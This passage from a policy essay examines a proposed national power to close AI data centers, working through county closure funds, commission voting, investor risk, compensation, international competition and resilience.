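British legislators have discussed a similar limit on dependence, but one that would protect customers instead of host communities. An amendment in the June debate would have stopped a company that manages other organizations' technology from serving too much of any one sector. A company already over the threshold would have had to reduce its customers, ending contracts if necessary. The legislator who proposed the amendment wanted to prevent one supplier's failure from crippling a whole sector.

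In the United States, Congress could not impose the budget limit directly, because the Supreme Court has barred it from ordering state governments, and the counties they create, to carry out federal policy. Congress could instead license a data center only after its owner and the county had signed an agreement containing the limit. States could also write the limit into their own laws.

Finally, each license would expire after ten years unless the commission renewed it. Under federal law, however, a license for a continuing activity stays in effect while a renewal application is undecided. A similar New York rule kept Greenidge running. Congress would have to exempt data center licenses from the federal rule, or an owner could stay open by delaying the decision on its renewal.

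### Ten sites in ten counties

Suppose ten counties each have a data center that pays $20 million a year in local taxes. Each county spends $100 million a year on routine services and may fund no more than 10 percent of that, or $10 million, with the data center's taxes. It saves the other $10 million in its closure fund.

If the data center closes, the fund replaces all of the lost $10 million in the first year and $2 million less each year after that. This gives the county time to find other revenue or cut spending.

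| Year after closure | Paid by the fund | Left for the county to replace or cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | none |
| 2 | $8 million | $2 million |
| 3 | $6 million | $4 million |
| 4 | $4 million | $6 million |
| 5 | $2 million | $8 million |
| 6 | none | $10 million |

The payments total $30 million, which the county can save in three years. More generally, if a data center pays *T* a year, the county spends *S* of it, and support declines evenly over *m* years, the years of saving needed are

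*S(m + 1) / [2(T − S)]*

A county that spent $18 million of the $20 million would need 27 years to save enough. The spending limit matters so much because it both reduces the loss and pays for the fund. Until the fund is full, the owner could guarantee the difference with a letter of credit. At 2 percent a year, a $30 million letter would cost $600,000 in the first year and less each year after.

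In the sixth year, the government decides to cut the computing power of the ten sites by 40 percent. The commission scores the sites on its published criteria, such as how well they protect AI models from theft, and lists the four with the lowest scores. If a legislature with one member from each county voted on each closure separately, the ten members could promise to protect one another, and nothing would close. With a single vote on the whole package, the four members with listed sites need six votes to reject it, so they must persuade two members whose sites are safe.

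They could offer those members help when the next list comes out. This is a weakness of a permanent commission, because everyone knows another list is coming. But the base closure rounds of 1991, 1993 and 1995 were only two years apart, and Congress let all three lists stand. A longer list is riskier because, with six sites on it, the members losing them would have enough votes to reject the list themselves, unless a president vetoed the rejection and raised the number needed to seven.

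After the vote, customers have a year to move their work, and the four counties start drawing on their funds. The other six sites continue under their licenses until the tenth year. If any of them no longer meets the criteria at that point, the commission can let its license expire without waiting for another list.

The example's assumption that every legislator has a site in their district is fairly realistic, since 373 of the 435 House districts already have a data center. The example is less realistic about who would object, because owners, customers and construction unions have influence far beyond the host county, and the fund pays none of them. A later Congress could also repeal the law just before a list took effect, or a state could let its counties spend the funds early.

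Counties that already depend on data centers would find the limit very hard to meet. Loudoun County receives roughly $1.2 billion a year from them, about 45 percent of its local taxes. If it could spend data center revenue equal to only 10 percent of its local taxes on routine services, the county would have to save more than $900 million a year and raise other taxes or cut services by the same amount. The limit would have to take effect there over many years or apply only to revenue from new sites.

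### Investors' risk and selective closure

Investors would demand a higher return from a data center that the government could close. If lenders provide $5 billion, expect a 0.5 percent chance of closure each year, and would recover half of their money after a closure, their expected loss is $12.5 million a year, which a profitable site could probably absorb. At a 2 percent chance, the expected loss is $50 million a year. Lenders may also charge extra because they have no good way to estimate the risk. Published criteria for closure would give them a basis for an estimate.

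The expiring license could cost an owner more than the risk of a listed closure. An owner that planned to recover a building's $2 billion cost over 30 years needs about $67 million a year, ignoring interest. If lenders refuse to count on a renewal, the owner must recover that money in ten years, which requires $200 million a year. A presumption that the commission will renew any license that meets the criteria would reduce that cost, but it would also make refusing a renewal harder.

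Compensating owners for all the profits they lose when a site is closed would protect investors, but the cost might discourage the government from ever closing one. Paying nothing would invite lawsuits under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. A fixed schedule, such as one that covers the undepreciated cost of the building but not future profits, would let both sides know in advance how much the government would owe. Owners that accepted the schedule before construction would have a weaker case for demanding more.

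A government could also abuse the power, for example by closing the sites of a company that had criticized it. Requiring legislators to accept or reject the whole list stops them from removing their allies' sites, but it cannot stop a biased commission from targeting particular companies. The GAO audit that exposed the Navy's poor records in 1991 is a useful precedent for checking a commission's decisions. An audit of data center closures should also report each company's share of the closures, because a few companies own many of the largest sites.

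Courts would have a larger role than they had in base closures, because the government owned the bases, while private owners have a constitutional right to a fair procedure. Congress could tell courts to settle compensation after a closure instead of delaying the closure, but a judge might still suspend one that looked like punishment. That protection justifies some delay, except in an emergency, when the commission could use its 30-day halt while the court heard the case.

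### Rival countries and work that moves

Closing American data centers could help other countries catch up. The United States had one third of the world's data centers in 2023. If it had the same share of the world's computing, cutting its computing by 40 percent would reduce the world total by only about 13 percent, and its rivals would keep all of their computing. This is a strong argument against large closures by one country alone.

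It is a weaker argument against being able to close sites, since a country need not use that ability. A government that cannot overcome resistance from its own counties cannot credibly promise other governments that it will reduce its computing. Other countries would also want proof that the closed sites had stayed closed. Narayan said that Britain would explore how its expertise in computer hardware could help check companies' claims about developing and operating AI, and similar methods might help governments check each other's promises.

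Customers can also move their work to another site, as federal agencies did when they closed their server rooms. If the government closed a site because it endangered its neighbors or had poor security, moving the work to a better site solves the problem. But a closure meant to reduce total compute fails if companies rebuild elsewhere. Pilz and Heim thought in 2023 that the world's data center capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40 percent a year, even if demand for AI surged. At that rate, new construction would replace a 5 percent cut in about eight weeks. The cut would last only with controls on new sites and old chips, like those in MIRI's draft.

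Britain has less control over where the computing work goes. Onwurah told the Commons that the British competition regulator estimates that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft have 70 to 80 percent of the country's public cloud market. Both companies can run software in other countries, so closing their British sites might interrupt British services without stopping a dangerous model. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a shutdown power would be a necessary safeguard but that Britain should also rely less on foreign providers. Civo would gain from that policy, but Britain does depend heavily on foreign providers.

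### Resilience and the right to resist

Spreading data centers across many places also helps keep services running when a storm or an attack disables one. A law that made companies concentrate their computing for easier closure would reduce that protection. The ten-site requirement does not do this, and it works better when sites can replace one another, which requires spare capacity. Six sites can take over the work of ten only if all ten were no more than 60 percent busy and the work does not depend on special equipment. The commission would have to check this before each list, and close the sites in stages if the rest were too busy.

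Some people would deny that resistance from host communities is a problem to overcome. A member of Congress who defends local jobs and schools is doing what voters elected them to do. Those voters may know things that a national commission does not, such as how few employers would replace a data center that closed. It would be inconsistent to respect a town's decision to refuse a data center but not its decision to keep one.

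When a town refuses a data center, the company can usually build somewhere else, but if a town keeps open a data center that is running a dangerous model, people who have no vote there share the risk. This difference supports a national power to close sites for dangers that extend beyond the county, but decisions about noise and water use should remain mainly local.

Under the requirement, residents could still oppose the original agreement, speak at the commission's hearings and ask Congress to reject the list, but their representative could no longer save one site through a private bargain with colleagues. Fairness is also a reason to have the closure fund, even if it did not change any votes, because a closure would benefit the whole country while one county bore the loss. That reason is strongest for counties that built their budgets around a data center before anyone told them it might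 have to close.
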